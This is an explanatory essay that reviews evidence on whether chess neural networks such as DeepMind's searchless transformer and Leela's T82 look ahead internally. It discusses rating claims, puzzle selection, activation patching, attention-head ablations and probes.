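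Goldberg says that this contradicts the claim to play without search, and strictly speaking he is right. The rule can stop a won game from ending in a draw, but the network has to reach the winning position without it, so the rule probably explains little of the network's strength. Goldberg also takes the aimless play as a sign that the network has no notion of a plan, but even a network that could calculate both mates in full might play aimlessly, because its training labels treated the shorter and longer mates as equal.

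### How strong is "grandmaster level"?

The claim to grandmaster strength comes from the 270M transformer's Lichess rating of 2895, earned in 174 games of blitz (fast chess, with a few minutes per player) against humans. Its rating against other programs, over 228 games, was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference of almost 600 points. Humans tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on and sometimes benefit when the network plays aimlessly. Humans and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than humans do.

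The post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, on the forum LessWrong, questioned the network's rating against human players. A player needs a FIDE rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, and the post's author guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings, perhaps more at the top. The author thought that a Lichess rating of 2900 might only just correspond to grandmaster play, and that 2300 could correspond to a FIDE rating of 2000. People who choose to challenge a program may also differ from ordinary opponents. DeepMind had recruited chess masters to comment on the network's style but reported no games against them.

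One of the paper's authors replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans. The post's author accepted this and updated the post to say the program is as good as described. A regular Lichess player commented that most grandmasters have blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800 there, which would make 2895 impressive.

These replies are strong evidence that the network plays blitz very well, but they don't establish its exact level. The 365 opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters, so a low number of losses is weak evidence of how well it plays against the strongest of them. The 6–0 result is more informative, because an equally strong opponent would lose six games in a row only 1 time in 64, and less often if draws were possible. But DeepMind had played several grandmasters and said it had beaten "some", and it had not published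 the games. Another commenter asked for games at tournament speed, which is a good test because a human plays better with more time and a network that runs once per move does not.

Two years later, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Beyond Search-Imitation* and chose the word "master" instead of "grandmaster". They found that nobody had tested any of these networks in slow games, and that the only reported result outside online blitz was a five-game exhibition. Lin and colleagues report that Leela's BT4 network won all five games against a human rated a little over 2100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because a player rated 2300 would be expected to score 76% against such an opponent and, ignoring draws, would win five in a row about a quarter of the time.

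The network's mistakes are better evidence about look-ahead than its title. The masters who studied its games found that a single tactical error decided most of its losses to other programs. In one game the network, playing Black, took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened an attack on it from White's queen, and the queen took it on White's next turn. Counting each side's moves separately and starting with the bishop's capture, White took the bishop on the fourth move. A player who reliably followed forcing lines to that depth would have avoided the mistake, so the network may follow some lines of that length, but it doesn't do so reliably.

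### Leela's networks and a mislabelled transformer

Commenters on LessWrong also wanted a comparison with the best Leela networks, which the first version of the DeepMind paper had left out. The Leela Chess Zero team published one within weeks, *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which covers puzzles with difficulty ratings between 2200 and 2800. The newest Leela networks did clearly better than DeepMind's 270M transformer when they chose moves by the value output. BT4 did better even when it used only its policy output and so ran once per move. The comparison was imperfect because the team ran 1,000 tests of its own but took DeepMind's scores from the published paper. Monroe and colleagues later found the Leela policy about level with the 270M transformer (93.5% against 94.2%) on DeepMind's full set of 10,000 puzzles, most of which were easier.

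The published version of the DeepMind paper includes a Leela network, T82, which supplied the Leela rows in the table above. Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as convolutional, but Jenner and colleagues describe it as a transformer, so at least one of them is wrong. In a convolutional network, such as AlphaZero's, each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares.

T82 is a transformer. The "24h" in its full name, T82-768x15x24h, matches the 24 attention heads per layer that Sandmann and colleagues report, and AlphaZero's convolutional design has no attention heads. The mistake of calling T82 convolutional probably came from Leela Chess Zero's download page, *Best Networks*, which lists the network with 768 "filters" and 15 "blocks". Those terms describe parts of a convolutional network, but the page uses the same column headings for BT4, which is a transformer. Ruoss and colleagues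 note that the details of T82's design were not public when they ran their tests.

With the label corrected, their results cover T82, the network used in the look-ahead experiments. Its policy output plays at 2292 on their scale and solves 88.6% of the puzzles in single passes. For their experiments, Jenner and colleagues adjusted T82 to take only the current position as input, without the preceding ones. According to Cruz, this did not weaken the network.

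Leela's own history offers a better comparison of convolutional networks and transformers. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that in a convolutional network, information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1, while attention can carry it there in one. The team's first transformer, BT1, appeared in 2022 and was only 13 points stronger in raw policy than T78, its best convolutional network. Later versions added a component that adjusts attention between squares to suit the position, so distant squares influence each other more when the lines between them are open. BT2 was 123 points ahead of T78, BT3 179 and BT4 270. BT4 has slightly fewer parameters than T78 and needs less computation.

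The training method stayed broadly the same throughout. Monroe and colleagues report that networks became about equally strong whether they trained on games played by convolutional or transformer versions of Leela. So most of the 270 points seem to come from how well the network moves information around the board. This would help a network follow a line of play, but it would also help it notice that a distant bishop guards a square.

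### Searchless play in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Monroe and colleagues published the fullest comparison so far of chess networks playing without search. They tested Leela-CF, their 191-million-parameter network with BT4's design, against DeepMind's transformers and a convolutional Leela network of similar size. The ratings are again relative to a rating of 2299 for the 270M transformer.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
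|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| 270M transformer | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Convolutional Leela, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Convolutional Leela, value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

The ratings have margins of error of 36 to 40 points, so the lead of Leela-CF's policy over the 270M transformer is likely but not certain. The difference in computation is much clearer, with the transformer using about 56 times as much. The transformer's score also varies between papers that used the same puzzles, from 93.5% in Monroe and Chalmers's table to 95.4% in DeepMind's. Differences of a point or two are therefore weak evidence that one network is better than another.

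Leela-CF's policy is 278 points stronger than the convolutional network's. Monroe and colleagues put the advantage at a little over 100 points when the full engine searches with each network. Search evidently makes up for much of the convolutional network's weakness.

Miłosz and colleagues asked whether a network could improve on what it had learned by imitating searches. Visit shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search, and a network playing alone reaches different positions from those in its training games. They had a released BT4 network play against itself without search and rewarded moves that improved its winning chances. To stop it from settling on a single style of play, they penalised it for abandoning moves to which the original network had given high probability. After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 rating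 points. Since it was the best of many versions, some of that small gain may be luck.

The new versions mostly learned to solve puzzles that the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the positions where the original chose a wrong move, the right move was its second choice. In 390 of these positions, the original had given the right move a probability below 5%, and the two versions that Miłosz and colleagues examined closely solved none of them. On this evidence, counting only the network's first choice understates how often it gives the winning move a high probability.

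Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version directly on puzzle solutions, keeping the test puzzles out of its training data. It solved 96.8% of a set of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 68% of puzzles rated 2400 or higher, up from 60%. In games, it was 258 points weaker than the original and scored about 22% against it. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of training positions. A network trained only on positions with a winning tactic may well play for one where none exists. The result confirms what the DeepMind table suggested, that a network can get much better at puzzles, where looking ahead should help most, while getting worse at playing chess.

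Miłosz and colleagues mention two other recent systems, which replace search with a fixed procedure of limited depth. One of them, DiffuSearch, builds something like a search into how the network generates its answer. Miłosz and colleagues consider the Leela network the strongest searchless player in games between programs.

### Longer mates

The results on forced mates of different lengths bear most directly on look-ahead. Chess players count only the winner's turns, but here we count both players' turns, so a mate in five takes nine moves. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original BT4 network on 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four, and on 4,465 mates in five. The network had to find a correct move at each of the winner's turns.

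| Mate in | Solved | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column roughly estimates how often the network finds the first move. A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, so the share of full solutions it finds falls faster with length than the share of correct first moves. If the correct first move turns a mate in five into an average mate in four, the network must find that move in 58.0/77.2 of cases, or about 75%. The positions left after the first move may be easier or harder than the average mate in four, so the estimate could be off by several points.

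The network's accuracy declines gradually as mates get longer. If it worked through moves one at a time up to a fixed limit, one might expect accuracy to collapse beyond that length. The gradual decline doesn't rule out such a limit, because many long mates begin with a move that looks strong for simpler reasons, such as a check that drives the king into the open. The network can play that move without finding the mate, then start afresh from the next position, where the mate is closer. The decline also doesn't show that the network looks ahead. Long mates are rarer in training and have less in common with one another, so they should also be harder for a network that only recognises patterns.

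### What can be inferred from strong play

These results do rule out simple memorisation. Of the test positions that Ruoss and colleagues drew from new games, 14.7% were also in the training data, mostly from openings, but only 1.33% of the puzzles were. Even if the 270M transformer solved all of those puzzles from memory, it must have solved 95.3% of the rest. Counting exact matches understates how familiar the puzzles are, since a position may differ from a training example only by an irrelevant pawn. But a network that can ignore that pawn has learned something more general than a list of answers.

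Ruoss and colleagues conclude that transformers can approximate sophisticated algorithms and are more than "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. Goldberg concludes from the same results that the network learned to match patterns in a way that generalises. Neither conclusion follows from how well the network plays, because its training rewarded only its answers and not how it reached them.

Two positions in Monroe and Chalmers's paper illustrate the problem. In one, a Leela program had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored its own side as winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. In a single pass, Monroe and Chalmers's largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. A short look-ahead could not have established the draw, because Stockfish's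 evaluation stayed wrong for more than 100 moves. The network had presumably learned from the results of earlier games that such set-ups hold. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows that a network can judge a position without calculating and still be more accurate than a deep search.

The other position comes from a famous game in which Nigel Short walked his king up the board to g5 to join an attack. The network finds all four king moves, which Monroe and Chalmers take as a sign of long-term planning. However, it chooses each move separately, from a new position. It could produce the same moves by planning the whole walk from the start or by rating the king as better placed one square further on at each turn.

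Unfamiliar positions offer a better test. Ruoss and colleagues tested the 9M transformer on Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The pieces move as usual, so a general procedure for following lines of play should still work. The network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539, which suggests that it relied heavily on familiar arrangements of pieces, at least early in the game. However, it was the smallest of the three networks, with half as many layers as the largest, the 270M transformer. Ruoss and colleagues do not report the same test for the 270M transformer, and even a smaller drop there would not show which computations the network was using.

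## Experiments inside Leela's network: the first evidence of look-ahead

You can't tell from strong play which computations produced it, so Jenner and colleagues intervened inside T82, the Leela network in DeepMind's tournament. They asked whether the network represents the move it would make two turns later, such as the rook's checkmate on h4 in the knight sacrifice puzzle, and whether its choice of its current move depends on that representation.

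Jenner and colleagues released a preprint in June 2024 and presented a revised paper at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The main numbers are the same in both. They called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint and "clear evidence" in the revision, which also includes new tests on the network's value output.

### The network

T82 has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which makes it about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Each layer first moves information between squares through attention and then processes every square separately. The second step is about a third of the size usual in transformers, so an unusually large share of the network's capacity goes to moving information around the board.

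T82's input gives the pieces and, for each square, the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. T82 therefore starts with the geometry of chess moves and only has to learn how to use it. Jenner and colleagues confirm that T82 learned from an earlier network's searches.

Jenner and colleagues removed the preceding positions from T82's input because patching would otherwise have required an invented history for every altered position. Leaving the history out changed the output a lot in some positions, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore trained the network a little further until it behaved the same with or without a history. Attention heads that they had already interpreted seemed to work as before, though they checked this only informally.

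### Which puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variations have at least three moves. To discard the easy ones, they used Little Demon 2, a much weaker convolutional network from the Leela project with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gives each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
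- T82 gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. For the knight sacrifice to qualify, T82 must favour the knight move in the starting position and the rook move when given the position after Black's capture as a separate input. Little Demon 2 must assign low probability to both of White's moves but high probability to the capture.

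Jenner and colleagues wanted to know what is hard for a network, so they did not measure difficulty by Lichess ratings, which are calculated from human attempts. They set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on the later experiments. This matters because someone with enough freedom in choosing puzzles could produce almost any effect.

They dropped the puzzles that T82 fails because they would not have known what to look for. A failing network may be following any of many wrong lines instead of the one right line. In the preprint, they gave a somewhat different reason, that nobody should expect a failing network to represent the best line at all. Sandmann and colleagues later tested this by repeating the experiments on puzzles where the network finds the winning move in an intermediate layer but then plays a different move.

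Even with such heavy selection, the results can support the claim that the network *sometimes* looks ahead, but they provide little evidence about how often. Jenner told Filan he guessed that some look-ahead is always going on, but that heuristics often settle the move anyway, so disturbing the look-ahead changes nothing. The experiments can't check this guess because they can't detect a mechanism that has no influence on the output.

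The puzzles are also "hard" only in a limited sense. The rook move in the example is an immediate checkmate, and Little Demon 2 gives it a probability of at most 10%. Selecting puzzles that Little Demon 2 fails removes those that the shallowest heuristics can solve. But T82 has about 280 times as many parameters, so when it solves one of the remaining puzzles, it may be looking ahead or using a pattern that the smaller network had no room to store.

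### A change that the weaker network overlooks

Patching requires a second board on which the winning move no longer works. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. They then narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They kept a candidate only if T82 gave the original best move less than 10% on the altered board.
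2. They discarded it if Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fell by more than 0.2. A fall of 0.2 would take a move from 10% to 8.3%, so the weaker network must barely react.
3. They discarded it if T82's value output rated the altered board clearly better for the player to move. Such a change often spoils the best move only by creating a better one, for instance by putting the opponent's queen where White can take it.
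4. From the remaining candidates, they took the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

In the example, the altered square is h6. The change was most likely an added pawn, which would block the column between h4 and the black king. The knight can still reach g6 and Black's pawn can still take it, but the rook no longer gives mate from h4. The change therefore affects what the 3rd move achieves but leaves the 1st move looking much the same.

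The procedure favours changes of this kind, because a change that spoils the first move directly is more likely to affect a weak network's output. The experiments therefore target future moves from the start. However, the filters use only the two networks' outputs, not information about where T82 stores anything, so they don't by themselves explain why one particular square should matter inside T82.

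### Patching h4

Jenner and colleagues ran T82 on the original board many times, each time replacing one square's activations after one layer with those from the altered board. With 64 squares and 15 layers, there are 960 places to test in each puzzle.

In the example, patching h6 does the most damage in the early layers, patching h4 does the most in the middle layers, and patching g6 does the most in the late layers. The results for h6 and g6 follow from the design of the test. The two boards differ only on h6, so patching it at the start is almost the same as altering the board. The network scores the knight move partly from the final activations on g6, so patching g6 near the end changes the score directly. Neither reason applies to h4, which is the same on both boards and is not involved in the knight's move.

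The average over all the puzzles shows the same pattern. After layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 ± 0.04 (two standard errors), enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. Those effects average 0.55 ± 0.01, enough to take the probability from 50% to 37%. The altered board as a whole lowers the log odds by at least 2.2 in every puzzle, because the selection rules require T82's probability for the right move to fall from at least 50% to below 10%.

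If T82 used only heuristics, it would still have to move information about h6 to the squares from which it scores the knight move. But it could send that information straight from h6 to g6, since attention connects any two squares in one step, or gather it on the king's square. A rule about the present position gives no particular reason to collect it on h4. Jenner told Filan that the comparison already allows for the possibility that h4 is simply an important square in this sort of position. A square that matters for ordinary reasons should often have the largest effect among the 61 comparison squares, yet that largest effect averages less than a third of the effect on the 3rd move's target.

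This seems a good answer to the suggestion that h4 is merely a busy square, and it counts against rules that judge the knight move by its immediate surroundings. It does not answer the LessWrong commenter's objection, because a network that recognised the whole combination as a pattern would also need information about h4.

The effects also vary between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. The team examined several of these by hand and could usually explain why, but he conceded that such explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers. Other effects were often large, with a move's probability falling from 50% or 60% to about 10%. The small margins of error on the averages cover only chance variation between puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues warn that unknown systematic errors could be much larger.

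#### The opponent's missing move

Patching the squares of the 2nd move has no comparable effect, which is odd if the network follows the line from the knight to the pawn to the rook. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why but offer two possible explanations. They had kept only puzzles with an obvious reply, so the network may have little to work out at the 2nd move. Alternatively, making the network overlook Black's best reply may not make White's move look any worse.

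The example supports the second explanation. The knight gives check from g6, and the capture is Black's only legal answer. A network that did not account for the capture would treat the knight move as checkmate and, if anything, rate it higher. Patching measures damage to the best move, so it is poorly suited to finding a representation of Black's reply in puzzles like this one. However, the rook's mate works only once the pawn has left the h column, and no experiment in the paper shows where T82 represents the pawn's departure.

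Another complication is that the 1st and 2nd moves share a target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, because so many of the selected puzzles begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures. In the example, both moves target g6. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked separately at the other 17%, roughly 3,800 puzzles, where the 2nd move's target counts as one of the "other" squares. It still showed no special importance. The 3rd move's target square did have an effect, but a weaker one than in the sacrifices.

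Jenner and colleagues had also expected the network to store future moves on both source squares, such as d4, and target squares, but they found the information mainly on target squares. They can't explain this either, but they saw the same pattern for the first move, so T82 at least seems to store present and future moves in the same way.

#### The value output

The tests on the value output use the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of a move. The results are similar overall, and patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the network's estimate of White's chances. The information on h4 therefore affects more than the score of one knight move. Jenner and colleagues expected the two sets of results to agree because the policy and value outputs share most of the network, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

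### One weight from h4 to g6

If the information on h4 helps to choose the knight move, something must carry it to g6. To find out what, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of T82's 360 attention heads in turn. The twelfth head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Its position fits the earlier results, in which the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target square matters most after layer 12.

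Vasil Georgiev, one of the paper's authors, first noticed the head and conjectured what it did. Of the head's 4,096 weights, the one that lets information flow from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's is the largest in 29.8% of the puzzles, compared with about 0.02% for a weight picked at random.

Jenner and colleagues then set this single weight to zero. In the example, this stops L12H12 from carrying information from h4 to g6 and leaves everything else in place. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

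A network of pure heuristics could contain a head that links squares by fixed geometry, but such a head would rarely give its largest weight to the link from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. In the example, these squares, h4 and g6, happen to be a knight's move apart, so a head that linked all such pairs would link them. However, the board has 336 such links, counting both directions. The geometric relation between the two target squares would also differ from puzzle to puzzle.

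It is harder to rule out a head that links a candidate move to whichever square is most dangerous for the opponent. In the starting position, however, a rook on h4 would not attack the king, because the pawn on h7 blocks it. For h4 to count as dangerous, the network must take into account that this pawn will capture on g6. It may do this by recognising a familiar pattern, but the pattern would have to include what happens after the sacrifice.

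The fall is also smaller than 1.5 in almost 90% of the puzzles, though a fall of that size is striking when only one number out of about 1.5 million has been removed. Jenner and colleagues say that other heads may also move information backward, which could explain why removing one route often has little effect. This is plausible, but they didn't identify the other heads.

A more serious limitation is that the results differ between sacrifices and other puzzles. When the 1st and 2nd moves have different target squares, the comparison reverses, and removing the single weight has less effect than removing the other 4,095. Patching the whole head also has a much smaller effect in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may do something different there. They tested whether it carried information to the 2nd move's target square instead, but cutting this link had even less effect.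 Their account of L12H12 fits sacrifices well but has little support elsewhere. The head may be specialised for sacrifices, which would make it closer to pattern recognition than the phrase "backward in time" suggests.

### Cutting a rook's lines from h4

The other experiment on attention concerns what happens after the 3rd move. Some of T82's heads, which Jenner and colleagues call piece movement heads, have weights that closely follow the legal moves of one type of piece. A "rook head", for example, mainly links squares on the same row or column. By inspecting attention patterns in random positions, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers.

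They left out the other pieces for practical reasons. Few of the puzzles begin with a king move. Pawns move differently when they capture, and separate heads seem to handle captures and ordinary moves. There are at most a few queen heads, perhaps because the network combines rook and bishop heads to represent a queen.

The existence of these heads is not evidence of look-ahead, because a network that only computed which pieces are under attack would need them too, and T82 receives the geometry of the moves with its input. Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network uses the heads to compute the effect of a piece that hasn't reached its square yet.

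In the example, they would cut the flow of information out of h4 in all 29 rook heads, except for the link from h4 to d4, where the rook now stands. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but could not use these heads to compute that a rook would give mate once it got there. This sets about 1,800 weights to zero, far more than the single weight in L12H12.

The knight sacrifice only illustrates the method. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect on puzzles whose principal variation continues past the 3rd move. In those puzzles, the value of the 3rd move still depends on what follows. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5.

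Two comparisons show how specific the damage is. Cutting the flow out of the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the square isn't important to piece movement heads in general. Cutting the flow out of a random square in the heads for the right piece also had little effect, so disturbing those heads isn't enough to cause the damage. The damage occurs when the cut combines the right square with the right piece, which together distinguish the 3rd move.

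No rook stands on h4, so a heuristic about threats in the present position would use lines that start from d4. Information that spreads from h4 along a rook's lines is useful mainly to a network that represents a rook there. The experiment is therefore better evidence of look-ahead than the one on L12H12, and it affects a much larger share of the puzzles.

One could still describe the result as a heuristic about the present position: a rook is dangerous if it can reach a square from which it would attack the king. To apply that rule, the network has to follow the rook's movement twice, from d4 to h4 and then from h4 towards the king. If it does so with the same heads wherever the squares are, the rule is much more general than a memorised mating pattern and, on Jenner's spectrum of generality, some way towards a procedure for looking ahead.

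The cut also applies to every layer at once, so it doesn't show when the network does this work. Piece movement heads probably serve simpler purposes too, so some of the damage may come from disrupting those. The comparison with random squares makes this less likely, but a random square is usually less contested than one about to be used in a combination. Cutting the lines from another contested square would have been a stricter test.

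### Reading h4 with a probe

Finally, Jenner and colleagues asked whether a simple probe could read the 3rd move from T82's activations. They modelled the probe on L12H12. An attention head computes its weights by comparing the activations of two squares through learned matrices, and in L12H12 the comparison between g6 and h4 often gives a high value. The probe makes the same kind of comparison with matrices of its own:

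Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of [*h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(*t*₁) + *c*]

Here *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and *h*(*y*) is the 768 activations on square *y* after a given layer. The matrices *U* and *V* each reduce a square's activations to 32 numbers. For each of the 64 squares, the probe multiplies the two sets of 32 numbers pair by pair and adds the products to get a score. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The learned constant *c* is the same for every square, so it cancels out in the division. The probe is bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations separately.

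In the example, the probe receives g6 from T82's policy output and should give h4 the highest probability. A second probe with the same form but separate matrices then takes the predicted target square and should identify the source square, d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the remaining 30%, about 6,750 puzzles. The accuracy for the target square mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. The same probe reaches only 15 ± 2% on a copy of T82 with random parameters, while guessing among the 64 squares would give under 2%. They sometimes describe the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but it is the accuracy for the move's target square.

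The high figure depends partly on the choice of puzzles. Each has a single best line and an obvious reply, and T82 plays the third move correctly when it reaches that position.

A network of pure heuristics might do fairly well on this test too. It might represent which squares each rook can reach and which squares around the king are weak, since both are useful for judging the present position. A trained probe could combine the two and arrive at h4, even if the network never did. The comparison with the random copy doesn't rule this out, because a random network has no knowledge of chess for the probe to combine. It shows only that the probe can't find the answer from scrambled information about the board. A better comparison would train the same probe to read a move that is just as easy to guess from the position but that would be useless for T82 to compute.

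Jenner was cautious about the probe for similar reasons. He told Filan that he would be worried about any claims about the mechanism if this were the only result. He found it encouraging that the probe's accuracy rises in later layers, as one would expect if the network worked out the future move as it went along. However, accuracy would also be expected to rise if the network built up better general features of the position.

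He also wanted an experiment in which adding something to the activations made T82 choose a different move, rather than just disrupting its choice of the best one. If inserting a representation of some other 3rd move made the network switch to the 1st move that prepares it, that would be hard to explain without look-ahead. The team had no such result.

### How the pieces might fit together

The network might solve the puzzle as follows. By about layer 10, h4 holds information about whether a rook there would give mate. Rook heads help compute this by relating h4 to the squares the rook would attack. L12H12 then moves the result to g6, where it raises the score of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues do not claim to have established such an account, and they list the lack of a precise description of the algorithm as a limitation.

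The account is missing several steps. No experiment shows how the network picks out h4 from the many squares that White's pieces could reach in two turns. The cut in the rook heads blocks information that leaves h4, but nobody traced how the consequences found elsewhere come back to influence the choice. It is also unknown how the pawn's capture, which makes the mate possible, fits into the account.

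Without these steps, the argument for look-ahead relies on ruling out other explanations. Jenner told Filan that the team could think of no other reason why such specific interventions had such large effects, but that it was hard to be sure there wasn't one. The case is stronger because the probe and the interventions have different weaknesses. To explain all the results, heuristics would need to account for the 3rd move's target square, the link to the 1st move and the dependence on the piece that moves there. The whole-combination patterns described earlier might do so if they were general enough.

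All the evidence concerns one line of play in each puzzle, so it can't show whether T82 compares lines. Jenner and colleagues came closest to testing this in an informal trial on a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack. Jenner told Filan that the network's evaluation stayed high when they disturbed one route but fell sharply when they disturbed both, as though either route were enough to win. The team never tested this systematically, because suitable puzzles are hard to find automatically. Cruz later adapted the altered boards to study alternative moves and longer lines.

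The heading of Jenner and colleagues' conference poster claims more broadly that transformers can learn to look ahead in a single forward pass. Because the claim is only that they can, one network is enough to support it, if one accepts the interpretation of the experiments. But Jenner and colleagues also note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Its rules are fixed, the network sees the whole position, and the puzzles have forced replies, so a future move will probably be available when its turn comes, which makes it worth representing.

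## Longer lines, alternative lines and the case against internal search

The results of Jenner and colleagues leave open how far ahead T82 can look and whether it compares lines. A commenter on Jenner's post thought that a network able to follow one line should be able to follow several in parallel, because networks usually have spare computing power. The commenter suggested looking for signs of this. Cruz examined both questions with the same network and methods and much of the same code.

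### Sorting puzzles by shared squares

Because sacrifices had given different results from other puzzles in the earlier experiments, Cruz labelled each puzzle by the target squares of its moves. The first move's square is number 1, and each new square takes the next number. In the knight sacrifice, the moves land on g6, g6 and h4, so the label is 112. Suppose instead that a white rook gives check on e8, the black king moves to h7 and the white queen mates on h5. All three squares are different, so the label is 123. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent moves a piece to a new square and the player captures it there. In a 111 puzzle, all three moves land on one square.

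The labels ignore source squares. Cruz split the 112 puzzles by where the pieces came from and found that this made little difference.

For three-move and five-move lines, Cruz reused the 22,000 or so puzzles from the original study. He also assembled 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, loosening the original conditions because too few puzzles met them. The weak network could give the 1st move a probability of up to 20%, and its prediction of the opponent's reply was no longer a criterion. T82 still had to give each of the first three moves at least 50%, but it did not have to find the 5th or 7th move on reaching those positions. A weak effect at the 7th move could therefore mean either that T82 can't look that far ahead or that it would have played a different move.

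### The 5th and 7th moves

Cruz concludes that T82 can process information up to seven moves ahead. He counts the present move as the first, so the seventh is the player's fourth turn, six moves after the present one.

Patching the 5th move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct 1st move in most of the five-move sets, though the size of the drop varies. Patching the 7th move's square has a small effect in most of the seven-move sets. Probes give similar results. In puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square and the rest all land on new ones, probe accuracy falls for moves further ahead, and for the 7th move it is only slightly higher than on a network with random parameters. Cruz considers the 7th move to be near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

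Miłosz and colleagues' figures imply that BT4, a later Leela network, finds the first move in about three quarters of mates in five, which take nine moves counting both sides. If BT4's look-ahead fades near the same limit, it must find many of these first moves without following the line to the end.

As before, patching the squares of the opponent's moves has little effect when those squares are distinct from the player's, but probes can read them with high accuracy, especially after layer 13. T82's activations therefore contain information about the opponent's replies, but it is unclear how the network uses it. In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, the 4th move is harder to read than the 5th. That is odd if T82 works through the line in order, because the player's 5th move depends on the opponent's 4th. It would be less surprising if T82 started from an attractive later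 move and worked backwards, or if the probe were picking out squares that look important on the current board.

### A pattern that recurs along the line

How much a future move's square matters depends on how that square relates to the two moves before it. The letters in this table stand for squares, and C is where the player's later move lands.

| Last three moves | What happens | Five-move example | Effect of patching C |
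|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the player's piece on A, and the player then moves to C | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The opponent moves to C, and the player captures there | 11233 | Weak |

Cruz found the same order for three-move puzzles, and a similar one for seven-move puzzles that began the same way. He suggests that T82 handles the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves with similar mechanisms.

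L12H12, the attention head that links the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's, follows this pattern too. Patching the whole head has the largest effect in the 112 puzzles, where it lowers the log odds by 0.73, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. In longer puzzles, Cruz cut individual links within the head. In the 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures on one square and then on another, the head carries information from the 5th move's square to the squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. When the pattern occurs twice in a line, the later occurrence often has the larger effect. In a few seven-move sets, the head also has a small role in carrying information from the 7th move's square to the 1st move's.

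This is better evidence of a general mechanism than the three-move result was. In an 11223 puzzle, the second capture is still three moves away and neither piece involved has to be on that square yet, but the head links the squares much as it would for a sacrifice on the current move. A network that had memorised each combination separately would be unlikely to reuse one head this way. On Jenner's spectrum from narrow rules to general procedures, the finding puts T82 somewhat closer to the general end. Cruz himself describes it as general pattern-matching.

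This still differs from how a search program passes values back up a tree, one move at a time. L12H12 sends information from the 5th move straight to the 1st. Each layer runs only once, so L12H12 can't carry information from the 5th move to the 3rd and then from the 3rd to the 1st. If T82 assembles the moves into a line, it probably does so mostly in earlier layers, and Cruz's experiments don't show how.

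The rule also has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, the last three moves have the form AAC, so the head should mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, but it mainly carries information from the 3rd move's square instead. In 12344 puzzles, the head seems to do something else entirely. Cruz analysed every set with at least 50 puzzles, so he didn't pick only the sets that fit. But he derived the rule from these results and didn't test it on new puzzles, which makes the exceptions harder to dismiss.

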